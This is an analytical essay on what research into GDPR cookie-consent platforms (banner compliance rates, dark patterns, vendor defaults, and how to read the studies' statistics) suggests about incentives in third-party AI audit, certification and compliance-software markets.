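# What consent-management platforms reveal about third-party AI assurance markets

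## What do consent tools and AI auditors each do, and for whom?

A consent-management platform (CMP) is a third-party product that shows a website's consent banner, records the visitor's choice and passes it on to other companies. Website owners in Europe buy or install CMPs because EU law forbids most online tracking unless the visitor has agreed to it. For *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) examined 254,148 websites across 31 countries. They found a banner or similar consent interface on 67% of the sites, and CMP companies had supplied 67% of those interfaces.

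AI assurance, a younger trade, is work that gives others grounds to trust claims about an AI system. Firms in this market audit, test or certify AI systems, or sell software that helps a company follow the rules. Both trades exist because companies have to show outsiders that they have behaved properly, and in both the company often picks and pays the firm that helps it do so. Researchers have studied consent banners for years and on a very large scale, so the consent market may hold warnings for AI assurance, though how far they apply depends on what each market sells.

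### A visit to a website

When someone opens a news site that carries advertising, the other parties involved are the publisher, who owns the site; the CMP; and the ad-tech firms, which use visitors' data to sell, target or measure advertising.

The publisher first pastes some of the CMP's code into its site and chooses which companies and purposes the banner will list. *What are Consent Management Platforms under the GDPR* (Santos, Nouwens and colleagues) describes what happens when a visitor loads the page. The visitor's browser fetches the CMP's script from a server that the CMP controls, which also reveals the visitor's IP address to the CMP. The script draws the banner, and the visitor accepts, refuses or adjusts the settings. The CMP encodes that choice in a string and stores it in the browser. The string lists the purposes and companies the visitor agreed to and identifies the CMP.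 Ad-tech firms' scripts can then request and read the string. Many CMPs write it in the format of the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), an advertising-industry standard.

Aziz and Wilson (2026) explain in *One String to Rule Them All* that CMPs can typically also restrict other companies' scripts and cookies. If a site does not use this function, a refusal has an effect only if each ad-tech firm respects it.

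Grover (2025), in *When User Consent Fails*, describes CMPs as part of an industry selling "compliance-as-a-service". After a user's visit, CMPs keep records of consent for their clients and retrieve them when an application or an enforcement authority requests them.

A company can be both a CMP and an ad-tech firm. Quantcast, for example, was also on the industry's list of advertising vendors. When Santos and colleagues installed Quantcast's CMP on an empty website of their own, the script that displayed the banner also loaded an invisible image, which set a cookie with a different value for each visitor before the visitor had responded to the banner. Publishers could not install the banner without this tracking cookie.

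### What counts as consent

The banners stem from Article 5 of the ePrivacy Directive, which lets a company store information on someone's device, or read information already there, only if that person has consented after receiving clear and comprehensive information about the purposes. The article exempts storage or access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication, or that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested, such as remembering a shopping basket. Cookies that track people for advertising ordinarily fall under neither exemption. The Directive dates from 2002, but it required people to opt in only after a 2009 amendment. Nouwens and colleagues link that change to Sony BMG's music CDs, which had secretly installed anti-piracy software on buyers' computers.

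The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Pre-ticked boxes and continued browsing therefore do not count. Consent is also not free if visitors must give it to enter a site. The technology-law society SCL reported in *European Data Protection Board* (2020) that guidelines from the EU's board of data protection regulators rule out "cookie walls", which make access to a service conditional on accepting cookies.

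For consent to be informed, a visitor must learn at least who will control the data and why. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) traces the invention of the consent-management platform to this requirement. In real-time bidding, companies compete in an automated auction to show an advertisement to a particular visitor. One company cannot simply pass its legal basis for using data to the next company, so someone has to collect consent that names each of them.

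Article 7 of the GDPR, *Conditions for consent* (2016), also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. A company that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person gave it, which is why a log of visitors' clicks has commercial value.

Some details of the consent rules remain unsettled. Nouwens and colleagues note that the French regulator treats closing a banner as a refusal while the Swedish one does not, and that the Danish regulator objects to green buttons as a nudge. The rules may change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position that would exempt some advertising cookies from consent, including those that measure contextual advertising, and make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). These changes are not yet law, and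 the European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

A company's responsibility under the GDPR depends on whether it is a "controller", which decides why and how to process personal data, or a "processor", which acts on a controller's behalf. The publisher is a controller for at least part of what happens on its site. In *Judgment in Case C-40/17* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an online clothes shop that had embedded Facebook's "Like" button. The court held that the shop had to obtain consent for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but was not in principle responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The ruling applied the GDPR's predecessor, but the GDPR keeps the distinction between controller and processor.

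The CMP's legal role is less clear. The TCF classes CMPs as processors, and Santos and colleagues acknowledge that this is the majority view. But they argue that a CMP becomes a controller when it adds its own tracking, sorts a site's trackers into legal categories, or designs a banner to manipulate visitors into agreeing. If so, CMPs would carry much more of the liability. Either way, the publisher keeps its own duty. Vendors claim that installing their interface will make a website compliant, which Nouwens and colleagues call "questionable".

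### What AI assurance firms sell

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AI assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". This definition covers four different products.

A technical evaluation measures some property of a program. If the program ranks job applicants, for instance, the evaluation might measure how often it ranks equally qualified men and women differently. Somebody else may have to decide whether the result is good enough.

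An audit compares the company or its system with stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the most advanced AI developers, defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims to provide assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An auditor of the ranking program would read the test results, and would also check who ran the tests and what the company did about any bad results.

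Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that something meets stated criteria. A customer can rely on the certificate without reading the evidence, so it matters who issued it. Accreditation is confirmation by a recognised body, UKAS in Britain, that an assessor is competent and impartial enough to certify others. The UK government found in September 2025 that certificates of competence in AI assurance already existed, that their quality was hard to establish, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of them.

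Compliance software, by contrast, might list a company's AI systems, prompt staff to complete risk assessments, run standard tests and file the results. The company operates the software itself, and the vendor gives no opinion on how well the company has done.

Who does the work matters as much as which product it is. Developers and companies that use a system can have their own staff evaluate or audit it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the trade-off between insiders and outside assessors. Insiders can see far more, but their conclusions lack credibility because their company wants to release the product, and safety teams can come under pressure to sign off early. Outside assessors are freer of that conflict but often cannot see enough to judge the risk. Compliance software blurs this distinction because an outside firm makes it, but the company's own staff enter the information and decide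 what to do with the output.

An outside assessor may still depend on the company it assesses. Under the auditee-pays model, the assessed company chooses and pays its assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that when auditors compete for these contracts, their work may decline into "rubber stamping" through bias that may be unconscious. Developers also mostly submit to assessment voluntarily, so an assessor who publishes something damaging may lose access to the next model, even if a charity paid for the work. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead of the assessed company, but *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends none of these options because there is little evidence yet on how well they work.

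### The two markets side by side

| | Consent management | AI assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The publisher | Often the assessed company; philanthropy also funds some assessors |
| Who does the work? | The CMP supplies the tool and the publisher sets it up | The company's own staff, an outside assessor, or staff using a vendor's software |
| Who is legally responsible? | The publisher, for consent to collect data and pass it on; ad-tech firms, for their own later use of it | Mainly the company that develops or uses the AI system, where a law applies |
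| Who relies on the result? | The publisher, ad-tech firms and regulators | Customers, insurers, investors, regulators and the public |
| Who is harmed if it is wrong? | The visitor, through tracking without valid consent | People the AI system affects, and anyone who trusted the assessment |

The main limit of the comparison is that a CMP is a compliance tool. It asks visitors for permission and records their answers, a task the law gives to the publisher. An auditor instead reports on whether the company has done its task properly, and a CMP does not certify its customer in this way. The nearest equivalent to a CMP in AI assurance is therefore compliance software. Evidence about CMPs applies fairly directly to such software, but applying it to auditors and certifiers requires a further argument about incentives.

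CMPs still do some work that overlaps with an auditor's. They often scan a publisher's site for trackers and sort them into categories, one of which is "strictly necessary". Santos and colleagues describe how OneTrust's scanner does this using a database that OneTrust runs. Classifying a tracker as strictly necessary means deciding that it needs no consent, which is the kind of judgement an auditor might make. But the CMP makes it on the publisher's behalf and does not vouch for it to anyone else.

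The parties who rely on the result also have different interests. An ad-tech firm that receives a false "yes" gets data it can use, at least until a regulator notices. An insurer that receives a false assurance about an AI system may have to pay for the damage, so it has reason to want strict auditors. If insurers and large customers gain influence in AI assurance, they could push against leniency, which ad-tech firms had much less reason to do.

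Despite these differences, the comparison is informative because both markets sell evidence of compliance to the regulated party. A publisher buys a consent banner partly for its log, which it can show to a regulator who asks for proof of consent. An AI company buys an audit report or certificate to show to regulators and to customers who cannot inspect the system themselves. Website visitors and job applicants have the most to lose from bad evidence, but they do not choose the supplier.

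## How often did consent tools fail the law they were sold to meet?

In each of the main studies since 2020, more than half of the sites or banners tested appeared to break at least one basic rule of consent. The exact share depends heavily on what was tested, because consent can fail in three ways. The banner's design may manipulate visitors, for instance with a bright "Accept" button and no "Reject" button. The banner may describe the site's cookies falsely or incompletely. The site may keep tracking people after they refuse. A site can fail in one of these ways but not another, and most studies have checked for only one or two.

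### The first counts

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reported an early count. Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. In September 2019 the researchers ran a scraper, a program that loads web pages and reads their code, on the 10,000 most visited sites in the UK. It looked for banners from five CMP vendors (Quantcast, OneTrust, TrustArc, Cookiebot and Crownpeak) and successfully read 680 of them.

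A banner passed if visitors had to consent through a positive act, such as clicking a button, if rejecting everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and if no optional purpose or company was ticked in advance. Only 80 of the 680 banners (11.8%) passed.

About a third of the sites accepted less than clear agreement as consent, such as scrolling, closing the pop-up or arriving on the page. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% made that button as easy to reach as "accept all". About 56% pre-ticked optional boxes. Of the 80 banners that passed, 73 came from Quantcast. Three of OneTrust's 165 banners passed, and none of Crownpeak's 83 did.

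Users who wanted to be informed also had a lot to read. Banners that identified the companies receiving data listed a median of 315. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged about 8,000 words, or half an hour of reading.

The same team tested whether design changed people's answers by recruiting 40 people in the United States, where real European banners would not interfere. Participants installed a browser extension that added invented consent pop-ups to sites they visited in their ordinary browsing, and each person answered 32 pop-ups. Removing "reject all" from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Adding controls for individual purposes or companies to the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

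Participants went past the first screen only 7% of the time, so moving the reject button one click away largely removes it. They selected particular purposes or companies in only 17 of the 1,280 answers, which means they almost never made the kind of specific choice the GDPR is designed for.

We can't reliably estimate the size of the effect from forty people, most of them young and with degrees, but removing the reject button from the first screen does seem to raise consent. In a 2025 literature review, Nouwens and colleagues found three later studies in which it did, by 13, 19 and 30 percentage points.

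Also in 2020, Matte, Bielova and Santos's *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* compared the consent strings on sites using the TCF with what visitors had done. According to Nouwens and colleagues, 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent a "yes" before the visitor had chosen anything, and a partly manual review of 560 sites found at least one violation on 54%. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, give the first figure as 10% and add that 5% of sites recorded consent after a refusal.

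These percentages are low compared with the others in this field, but a false consent string is a serious fault because ad-tech firms act on it and a publisher may later present it as proof of consent.

*Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection* (Bollinger et al., 2022) examined how almost 30,000 sites using Cookiebot, OneTrust or Termly described their cookies. These three CMPs label each cookie with a stated purpose, so the researchers could check whether the labels were right. Well-known cookies were often labelled with the wrong purpose, according to *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026).

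Bollinger's team looked for eight kinds of violation, and only 5.3% of the sites had none. But Bouhoula and colleagues point out that most of the eight tests rely on labels for individual cookies, which few CMPs provide and the law does not require. A CMP that labels nothing would escape those tests.

### Tracking after a refusal

Bouhoula and colleagues built a scraper that could click a cookie banner's buttons, because reading the banner alone cannot show whether "Reject" works. They started from a list of 97,090 sites popular in 15 countries and visited 85,443 of them, in eleven languages. The scraper visited each site with a banner up to five times, making a different choice each time: accepting cookies, rejecting them, closing the banner, saving the default settings or ignoring the banner. After each choice, it browsed several pages of the site and recorded the cookies.

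The researchers then used a machine-learning model to identify which of those cookies served analytics or advertising, the purposes that normally need consent. Because the model sometimes misclassified cookies, they counted a site as tracking only if it set at least two for these purposes.

Of the 16,231 sites with a reject button, 65.4% set tracking cookies after the program pressed it. Among the 48,843 sites with a banner, 73.4% set tracking cookies before the program interacted with it. Almost a third of the sites with tracking cookies seemed to have no banner. The share was about a quarter after allowing for banners the program missed.

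Some sites claim a "legitimate interest" in tracking, a GDPR ground for using data without consent. Only 16.2% of the sites that ignored a refusal relied on it, and a taskforce of European regulators has said it cannot replace consent for these cookies.

The researchers checked their method by hand on 500 randomly chosen sites. The program had caught 49 of the 78 sites that ignored a refusal and had wrongly flagged five others. So about nine in ten of the sites it flagged had ignored a refusal, but it missed more than a third of the real cases. The 65.4% might still be too high, because the model grouped all analytics cookies with advertising. Nouwens and colleagues note that some countries exempt cookies that a site needs to measure its own quality, if they do not affect the visitor's private life. The model may have counted some of these lawful cookies as tracking.

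The same crawl found that on 26.1% of the sites with a banner, the first screen did not mention analytics or advertising although the site used cookies for them. The figure fell to 20.5% once the program had opened the settings and read the text there. Vague wording such as "to improve user experience" counted as a failure. That seems fair, since consent has to be specific, but it means some of these sites had given an explanation that was too vague, rather than none.

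The results also varied with a site's popularity, and in an awkward direction:

| | Sites ranked in a country's top 1,000 | Sites ranked around 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks visitors but has no banner | 24% | 56% |
| Does not declare tracking purposes | 16% | 35% |
| Ignores a refusal | 70% | 57% |

The most popular sites had banners that looked more compliant than those on less popular sites, but they were more likely to ignore users' choices. An inspector who checked only the banners would have wrongly ranked the popular sites as better at respecting those choices. In any market for evidence of compliance, the parts of a product that a regulator or customer can easily see may be a poor guide to the rest.

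### The 2025 count of banner designs

Nouwens and colleagues returned to banner design with a much larger sample. Between 12 August and 4 September 2024, their scraper tried the 10,000 most popular sites under each of 31 countries' own web domains, such as .fr or .pl, though five small countries had fewer sites to offer. It loaded 254,148 sites and found banners on 169,901. To pass, a banner had to meet three conditions:

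- **Equal choices.** The first screen had both an accept and a reject option, and the two were similarly prominent.
- **No pre-ticked boxes.** Optional purposes were switched off until the visitor chose them.
- **Specific choices.** Visitors could consent to particular purposes or companies, through checkboxes on the first screen or through a settings option.

Only 25,789 banners, or 15%, passed. The most common fault was having no reject option on the first screen, which affected 56% of banners. Thirty percent gave no way to make specific choices, 24% made rejecting harder to see than accepting, and 3% had pre-ticked boxes. These figures overlap because many banners had several of these faults. About 9% had no buttons and probably just announced that the site used cookies.

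The researchers scored each button's prominence by its size, colours, contrast and borders. They treated two buttons as equally prominent if their scores differed by less than 0.5, a cut-off they chose by looking at where the scores divided into two clusters and then inspecting examples on either side. Another team might have chosen a different cut-off, but that would not affect the 56% of banners that had no reject option to compare.

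The researchers favoured the publisher in doubtful cases. They counted "accept necessary cookies" as a way to reject, and assumed that a settings button led to real choices. They did not test whether the information was adequate, whether people could withdraw consent later, or whether tracking began before the visitor answered. A manual check of 3,100 screenshots showed that the scraper detected accept and reject buttons almost perfectly but was much worse at detecting pre-ticked boxes. Most of its errors with these were missed boxes, so the 3% is probably too low.

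For these reasons the researchers regard 15% as a ceiling on the true rate of compliance. That is broadly right, but the test would wrongly fail a site that uses only strictly necessary cookies, which may lawfully show a notice with no reject button. The study did not record cookies, so we can't tell from it how many such sites there were. They are unlikely to change the estimate much, because Bouhoula and colleagues found that many sites with banners set tracking cookies.

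Pass rates differed between countries, from 28% in Spain to 3% in Slovenia. They differed even more between vendors:

| CMP | Banners found | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify | 1,431 | 65% |
| tarteaucitron | 1,153 | 54% |
| iubenda | 2,143 | 48% |
| OneTrust | 9,101 | 41% |
| Usercentrics | 19,549 | 17% |
| CookieYes | 14,102 | 8% |
| InMobi | 2,678 | 8% |
| Osano | 8,037 | 4% |

The two CMPs with the highest pass rates, Shopify and tarteaucitron, are small and unusual. Shopify runs online shops and builds the banner into its own platform, while tarteaucitron is an open-source script popular in France. Vendors evidently did not need a high pass rate to win customers, since the two most widely used CMPs, Usercentrics and CookieYes, together supplied 30% of the CMP banners in the study, and most of those banners failed.

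### What the regressions show

Nouwens and colleagues then compared four possible predictors of whether a site complies: its CMP, its popularity, whether the national regulator had published guidance on banners, and whether the regulator had issued fines. The choice of CMP accounted for 17.8% of the variance in compliance, guidance for 0.8% and popularity for 0.1%. Fines had no detectable effect.

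"Variance explained" has a narrow meaning here. Give every site a score of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Now guess each site's score using the average for all sites, square the errors and add them up. Then guess again, this time using the average for sites with the same CMP. The share of variance explained, known as R², is the proportion by which the total shrinks:

R² = 1 − (squared errors using each CMP's average ÷ squared errors using the overall average)

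An R² of 17.8% therefore means that knowing a site's CMP moderately improves the guess, but the figure is not the share of failures that CMPs cause.

It also does not establish that CMPs cause any of them. Publishers choose their CMP, and a company that takes the law seriously may both pick a strict vendor and set up its banner carefully. Shopify's customers are all shops on one platform and may differ from other publishers in ways unrelated to the banner. To separate the vendor's influence from the publisher's, researchers would have to examine each tool's defaults and what its customers change.

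A low R² can understate how much a factor matters. The GDPR applies in all 31 countries, so it explains none of the variation between these sites, although hardly any of the banners would exist without European law. Guidance might likewise matter more than the R² of 0.8% suggests. In a regression that included all four factors, sites in countries with guidance were 2.8 percentage points more likely to pass.

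The finding on fines is weaker still. The researchers warn that no complete record of fines exists and that their result does not prove fines ineffective. The analysis did not record the size of a fine or how long ago a regulator imposed it, and both could matter. Regulators may also issue more fines where banners are worse, which would hide any benefit. Guidance and fines vary only by country, so the analysis effectively has 31 cases, however many websites each country contributes.

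The regressions have another problem, which concerns their baseline. The statistics in the paper imply 270,369 observations, about 16,000 more than the number of sites the scraper loaded. But 270,369 is exactly the number of web addresses it tried. The paper does not explain this, but the likeliest reading is that the regressions included every address:

| Result of the visit | Addresses |
|---|---|
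| Banner from an identified CMP | 113,274 |
| Banner with no identified CMP | 56,627 |
| Site loaded, no banner found | 84,247 |
| Site unreachable or blocked the scraper | 16,221 |
| **Total** | **270,369** |

If so, the "no CMP" category combined the last three groups, and nearly two-thirds of that combined group had no banner that could pass the test. This would explain the model's low baseline, a predicted pass rate of 2.6% for very popular sites with no CMP in countries without guidance or fines.

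The paper reports gains over that baseline of 36.9 percentage points for OneTrust, 13.6 for Usercentrics, 4.8 for CookieYes and 1.1 for Osano. The researchers present these as comparisons with banners that publishers had probably built themselves. If most sites in the baseline had no banner, the comparison overstates every vendor's gain.

The published figures allow only a rough estimate of a fairer baseline. The paper gives separate pass rates for twenty CMPs. Excluding their banners leaves about 81,000, some home-made and some from smaller vendors, and 9.6% of these passed. OneTrust and Usercentrics still beat that rate, but CookieYes (8%) and Osano (4%) fall below it, so publishers who bought either of these two may have done no better than publishers who built their own.

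The 17.8% would also change, because part of it reflects the difference between having a banner and having none. Recalculating from the published vendor counts with only real banners gives an R² between 12% and 16%. The choice of CMP would still be a far better predictor than guidance.

### Withdrawing consent

None of the large counts described so far tested whether withdrawing consent was as easy as giving it, which the law requires. Singh and colleagues tested this between January and October 2025. They started with 14,000 sites: 10,000 from a global ranking, 2,000 from the EU and 2,000 with American .us addresses. Their program found only 1,960 banners, including 838 on the EU sites and 84 on the American ones.

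The program searched each page for wording such as "manage cookies" or "withdraw consent", and for the small icons that some CMPs place in a bottom corner. It found no way to withdraw consent on 358 of the 838 EU banners. The other 480 had one, but the researchers classed withdrawal as "hard" on 275 of them. People could withdraw easily on the remaining 205, about a quarter of the EU total.

"Hard" is a strict label. It applied if any one of the following was true:

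- The first screen did not say that people could change their minds.
- Finding the control took more than two steps.
- Completing the withdrawal took more than two actions.
- Withdrawing took more actions than consenting had.

A site would therefore fail if people could accept in one click but needed two to withdraw. This test follows the wording of the law quite closely, but a failure could be anything from a small inconvenience to a real obstacle.

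The paper's regional figures for how often withdrawing consent was hard are not directly comparable. The EU figure of 57% is a share of the banners that allowed withdrawal at all, while the American figure of 38% and the global figure of 41% are shares of every banner. Calculated the same way as the EU figure, the American rate would be 84% and the global rate 70%, which would make the EU rate the lowest of the three instead of the highest. The recalculated American rate would rest on only 38 banners.

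Other results raise doubts about the program or the way the paper reports its output. The program recorded no highlighted accept buttons and no pre-selected options on any of the 1,960 banners, although Nouwens and colleagues had found thousands of banners with pre-ticked boxes a year earlier. The paper also says that highlighted accept buttons are common with two CMPs. One researcher labelled the 500 sites used in the accuracy tests, and a second person checked only 50 of them. The study is good evidence that withdrawal is often difficult, but its exact percentages deserve less trust than those from the larger counts.

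### Why the rates do not form a trend

The 2020 pass rate of 11.8% and the 2025 rate of 15% aren't directly comparable, because the first covers UK sites using five CMPs and the second covers every kind of banner in 31 countries. On UK sites alone, the 2025 rate was 21%, which would suggest much faster improvement than the 15% does.

The tests also differed. The 2020 test counted clicks and ignored colour and size. The later one failed banners with a faint reject button and also required some way to make specific choices. But it checked for pre-ticked boxes only on the first screen, while the 2020 test also covered later screens.

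Individual vendors' results are hard to compare between the 2020 and 2025 studies. Quantcast had by far the highest pass rate in 2020, at 26%. InMobi, which now owns Quantcast's CMP, had a pass rate of 8% in the 2025 study. OneTrust's rate rose from 2% to 41%. Some of these differences may reflect real changes in the products, but the figures cannot show how much, because both the test and the sample had changed.

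Bouhoula and colleagues demonstrated the problem directly. They picked out sites that used the same CMPs, or the same industry standard, as three earlier studies had examined, and ran their own test on them:

| Sites | Failure | Original study | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five CMPs in the 2020 UK study | Consent assumed before a choice | 32.5% | 72.2% |
| TCF sites, as in Matte and colleagues | Consent assumed before a choice | 10% | 85.6% |
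| TCF sites, as in Matte and colleagues | Refusal ignored | 5% | 81.9% |
| OneTrust, Cookiebot and Termly, as in Bollinger and colleagues | Consent assumed before a choice | 69.7% | 66.0% |
| Cookiebot, as in Bollinger and colleagues | Refusal ignored | 66.4% | 55.2% |

Most of the gap between the first three rows probably comes from what each team measured, so the rows are weak evidence that compliance collapsed within a few years. The 2020 UK study recorded which actions a banner treated as consent. Matte's team read the choice the CMP had stored. The re-test looked at the cookies the site set, and a site can correctly store a refusal and still set advertising cookies.

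Bollinger's team also examined actual cookies, and its results are much closer to those of the re-test. The fall from 66.4% to 55.2% on Cookiebot sites may therefore be a slight but real improvement over two years, as Bouhoula and colleagues suggest.

Even studies that measure the same failure may divide by different totals. Singh and colleagues report that 23% of EU banners had a "fake opt-out", meaning that cookies continued after a refusal. That is a share of all banners, including those with no option to refuse, while the 65.4% in the 2024 study covers only sites with a reject button. In a separate check of their program, Singh and colleagues found that 58% of sites kept setting other companies' cookies after an opt-out.

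Estimates also depend on which websites a study samples and which CMPs it looks for. Nouwens and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that sampled between 100 and more than four million sites. Some used global rankings and others national ones, and many looked only for a handful of well-known CMPs. Before 2025, the highest estimate of the share of banners or sites using a CMP was 15%. The 2025 study found one on 45% of sites, and the researchers think the difference is largely because they searched for more vendors.

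Reject buttons have become more common, a change that does appear across many studies with different methods. Most counts from 2020 found them on fewer than 10% of banners, while recent counts found them on 22% to 61%. Differences in method could explain part of a rise that large, but probably not all of it.

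## Was the fault in the tool or in how websites set it up?

A consent banner may break the law because the product is bad or because the publisher set up a good product badly. The vendor decides what the product can do and how it looks by default. The publisher picks a plan, changes any settings it wants, and connects the banner to the trackers on its site. If publishers are choosing bad settings, regulators have to pursue them site by site, but if the fault is in a vendor's defaults, correcting one product could fix thousands of sites. Companies that buy AI compliance software also have to set it up, so a regulator inspecting them could face the same question.

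Differences between vendors can't settle the question alone. All twenty CMPs for which Nouwens and colleagues gave pass rates had some banners that passed and some that failed, and even Osano supplied 359 that passed. Each product could therefore meet a fairly generous test, at least on some plans, but only two did so on more than half of their sites. Careless publishers would produce this pattern, and so would poor defaults that most publishers never changed.

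### What the tools did by default

Toth, Bielova and Roca (2022), in *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs*, examined what vendors supply before a publisher changes anything. In 2021 they installed each CMP on a separate website of their own that had no text, advertising or trackers. They followed the vendor's instructions, chose the GDPR version when asked and left the other settings alone, so any fault in the resulting banner was the vendor's.

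The researchers tested ten services from five companies: three from CookiePro (a OneTrust brand), three from Cookie Script, two from Cookiebot, and one each from Quantcast and Crownpeak. Prices ranged from free to $1,000 a year. Earlier legal work had listed 22 requirements for valid consent, and the researchers focused on one, that refusing should be as easy as accepting.

Six of the ten default banners made "Accept" more prominent than "Reject". CookiePro's free service for account holders showed no reject button on the first screen. CookiePro's other free product, a banner builder that needs no account, was the only service that gave the two buttons the same font, colour and size on the first screen. The builder's second screen put "Allow All" at the top and "Reject All" at the bottom.

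The six unequal banners came from only three companies, a small sample of vendors. Regulators also disagree about how much a button's colour matters. Omitting the reject button is a clearer fault, but only one service did so. Still, paying did not remove the imbalance, which appeared in both the free and paid plans from Cookiebot and Cookie Script.

CookiePro's two free products also make differences among one vendor's customers harder to interpret. Two publishers could each use a different CookiePro product, keep the default settings, and end up with an equal reject button on one site and none on the other.

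The default list of advertising companies varied even more. Quantcast's banner requested consent for every company registered with the industry's framework, which had 751 in May 2021. A publisher could add another 641 from Google's list with one click, but had to remove companies by hand. CookiePro's free builder did not let the publisher edit the list. Seven of the ten services named only companies that a scan had found on the site or that the publisher had added, so requesting consent for hundreds of companies was a choice by particular vendors.

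A banner that was accurate when installed could become inaccurate later. If the publisher added a tracker, the banner might not mention it until the publisher updated the list or the CMP next scanned the site. Automatic scans were often monthly, and Cookiebot charged its paying customers an extra €62 a month for daily ones. The banner could therefore be wrong for weeks, partly because the publisher hadn't updated the list and partly because the vendor charged extra for frequent scans.

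Vendors also supplied options that a publisher could misuse. Quantcast let publishers redirect visitors to another page if they refused consent. The publisher had to turn this option on and choose the page. Quantcast's documentation suggested an advertising-free version of the site, a reduced version, or a page explaining why consent was important. An advertising-free version might be a fair alternative, but a page containing only an appeal to reconsider could amount to forcing consent.

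### Do publishers keep the defaults?

Toth and colleagues used empty websites, so they could not observe what real publishers change. Santos and colleagues argue that publishers will generally leave the list of companies alone, citing behavioural research showing that people tend to stay with whatever option takes the least effort. To shorten Quantcast's list, a publisher has to find a separate screen and exclude companies one at a time.

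This is reasonable, but the research is about people's choices in general, and a business facing a fine might take more care. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* offers more direct evidence. It reports that one set-up nearly always requested consent for 542 companies with a single click. That number should have varied from site to site if publishers had chosen their own advertising partners, so its consistency suggests that few of them edited the list.

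There is less evidence about button design. The high failure rates of popular CMPs fit the idea that publishers keep unequal buttons because they are the default. But publishers may also choose them deliberately to get more consent, and a screenshot of the finished banner looks the same either way.

### Sales pressure and false alarms

Publishers who buy a CMP because they don't understand the law can't easily question what the vendor tells them. Toth and colleagues found that vendors exploited this. CookiePro labelled its most expensive plan "popular", and its free trial required a payment card, which the company could charge automatically when the trial ended. Quantcast's sign-up form used one checkbox for both accepting its privacy policy and agreeing to marketing messages. LiveRamp, a company with roots in data broking, hid its contact form from visitors who refused its cookies. After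 the researchers accepted the cookies and filled in the form, they received about two marketing emails a week.

Several vendors advertised how much consent they could obtain. Crownpeak described its product as "Made for Marketers" and its competitors' as made for compliance or privacy. CookiePro offered to "maximize opt-in" and sold A/B testing, which shows different banners to different visitors to find out which gets more consent. A publisher that followed this advice would choose its own settings, but with the vendor's help and towards a goal the vendor had recommended.

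The empty websites also served as a test of the vendors' tracker scanners, because an accurate scanner should have found nothing to worry about. CookiePro's scanner found no cookies but still rated the site "High Risk" because the site had no privacy notice, cookie notice or consent banner. Its report warned of "a particularly high risk" under European privacy law and advised the publisher to seek legal advice. Cookie Script's scanner also found no cookies, but displayed "Add cookie compliance" beside an exclamation mark. Cookiebot's report listed one cookie, which Cookiebot's own banner would set if the researchers installed it.

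A site without trackers doesn't need a consent banner, so these warnings encouraged publishers to buy something they didn't need. The test could show only false alarms, though, because measuring how often scanners miss real trackers would require sites with known trackers.

Installing a banner could add tracking to a site that had none. Cookie Script's free banner linked to a public scan report, and opening that page triggered 41 requests to other companies and set six cookies without the visitor's consent. Quantcast's banner came with a Quantcast tracking cookie, and an update on 5 March 2021 delayed that cookie until the visitor consented. Publishers received the update automatically because the banner's code loads from Quantcast's server. A vendor could add tracking in the same way without telling publishers.

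Not every vendor agreed to be studied. The researchers told the companies they contacted that their work was academic. OneTrust gave them a presentation call but refused them a trial, even though they were ready to pay. The researchers later bought a CookiePro plan online. LiveRamp said its service was "only for publishers" and did not contact them again. TrustArc did not reply within a month, and its terms forbid any "attempt to discover any source code or underlying ideas or algorithms" without written agreement. The findings therefore come from services that anyone could sign up for online, and the defaults of products sold through sales teams may be better or worse.

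### What happens when a site adopts a CMP?

A CMP with bad defaults is not necessarily worse than no CMP. In *Markets for Consent*, Zac and Bechtold (2026) followed 32,899 websites in 12 European countries for eight months. They treat adopting a CMP as a decision to buy compliance from a specialist rather than handle it in-house. Sites that adopted a CMP processed less personal data and committed fewer privacy violations on average. Adoption did not significantly change how common dark patterns were.

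This combination makes sense if CMPs are better at technical tasks than at restraining their customers. Software can automatically hold back trackers until a visitor answers, which a small publisher might never manage alone. Giving "Reject" the same prominence as "Accept" is technically trivial, but the publisher then gets fewer consents. This is only one possible explanation, and an average near zero could also mean that some vendors reduce dark patterns while others add them.

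Zac and Bechtold also found that CMPs with aggressive tracking strategies and ties to ad-tech firms were over-represented among the larger providers. Some of the most widely used CMPs may therefore serve visitors badly, even though adopting a CMP is beneficial on average.

As with the vendors' pass rates, these results are hard to interpret because publishers chose which CMP to use, if any. The abstract of *Markets for Consent* reports average differences without giving their size or explaining how the study dealt with that choice. The bias could go either way. Careful publishers may be more likely to buy a CMP, which would make the product look better than it is. But *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024), which covers nine years of web data, suggests that the GDPR created a need for CMPs particularly among sites with advertising and tracking. If CMP customers start with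 more trackers than other sites, a simple comparison would make the product look worse than it is.

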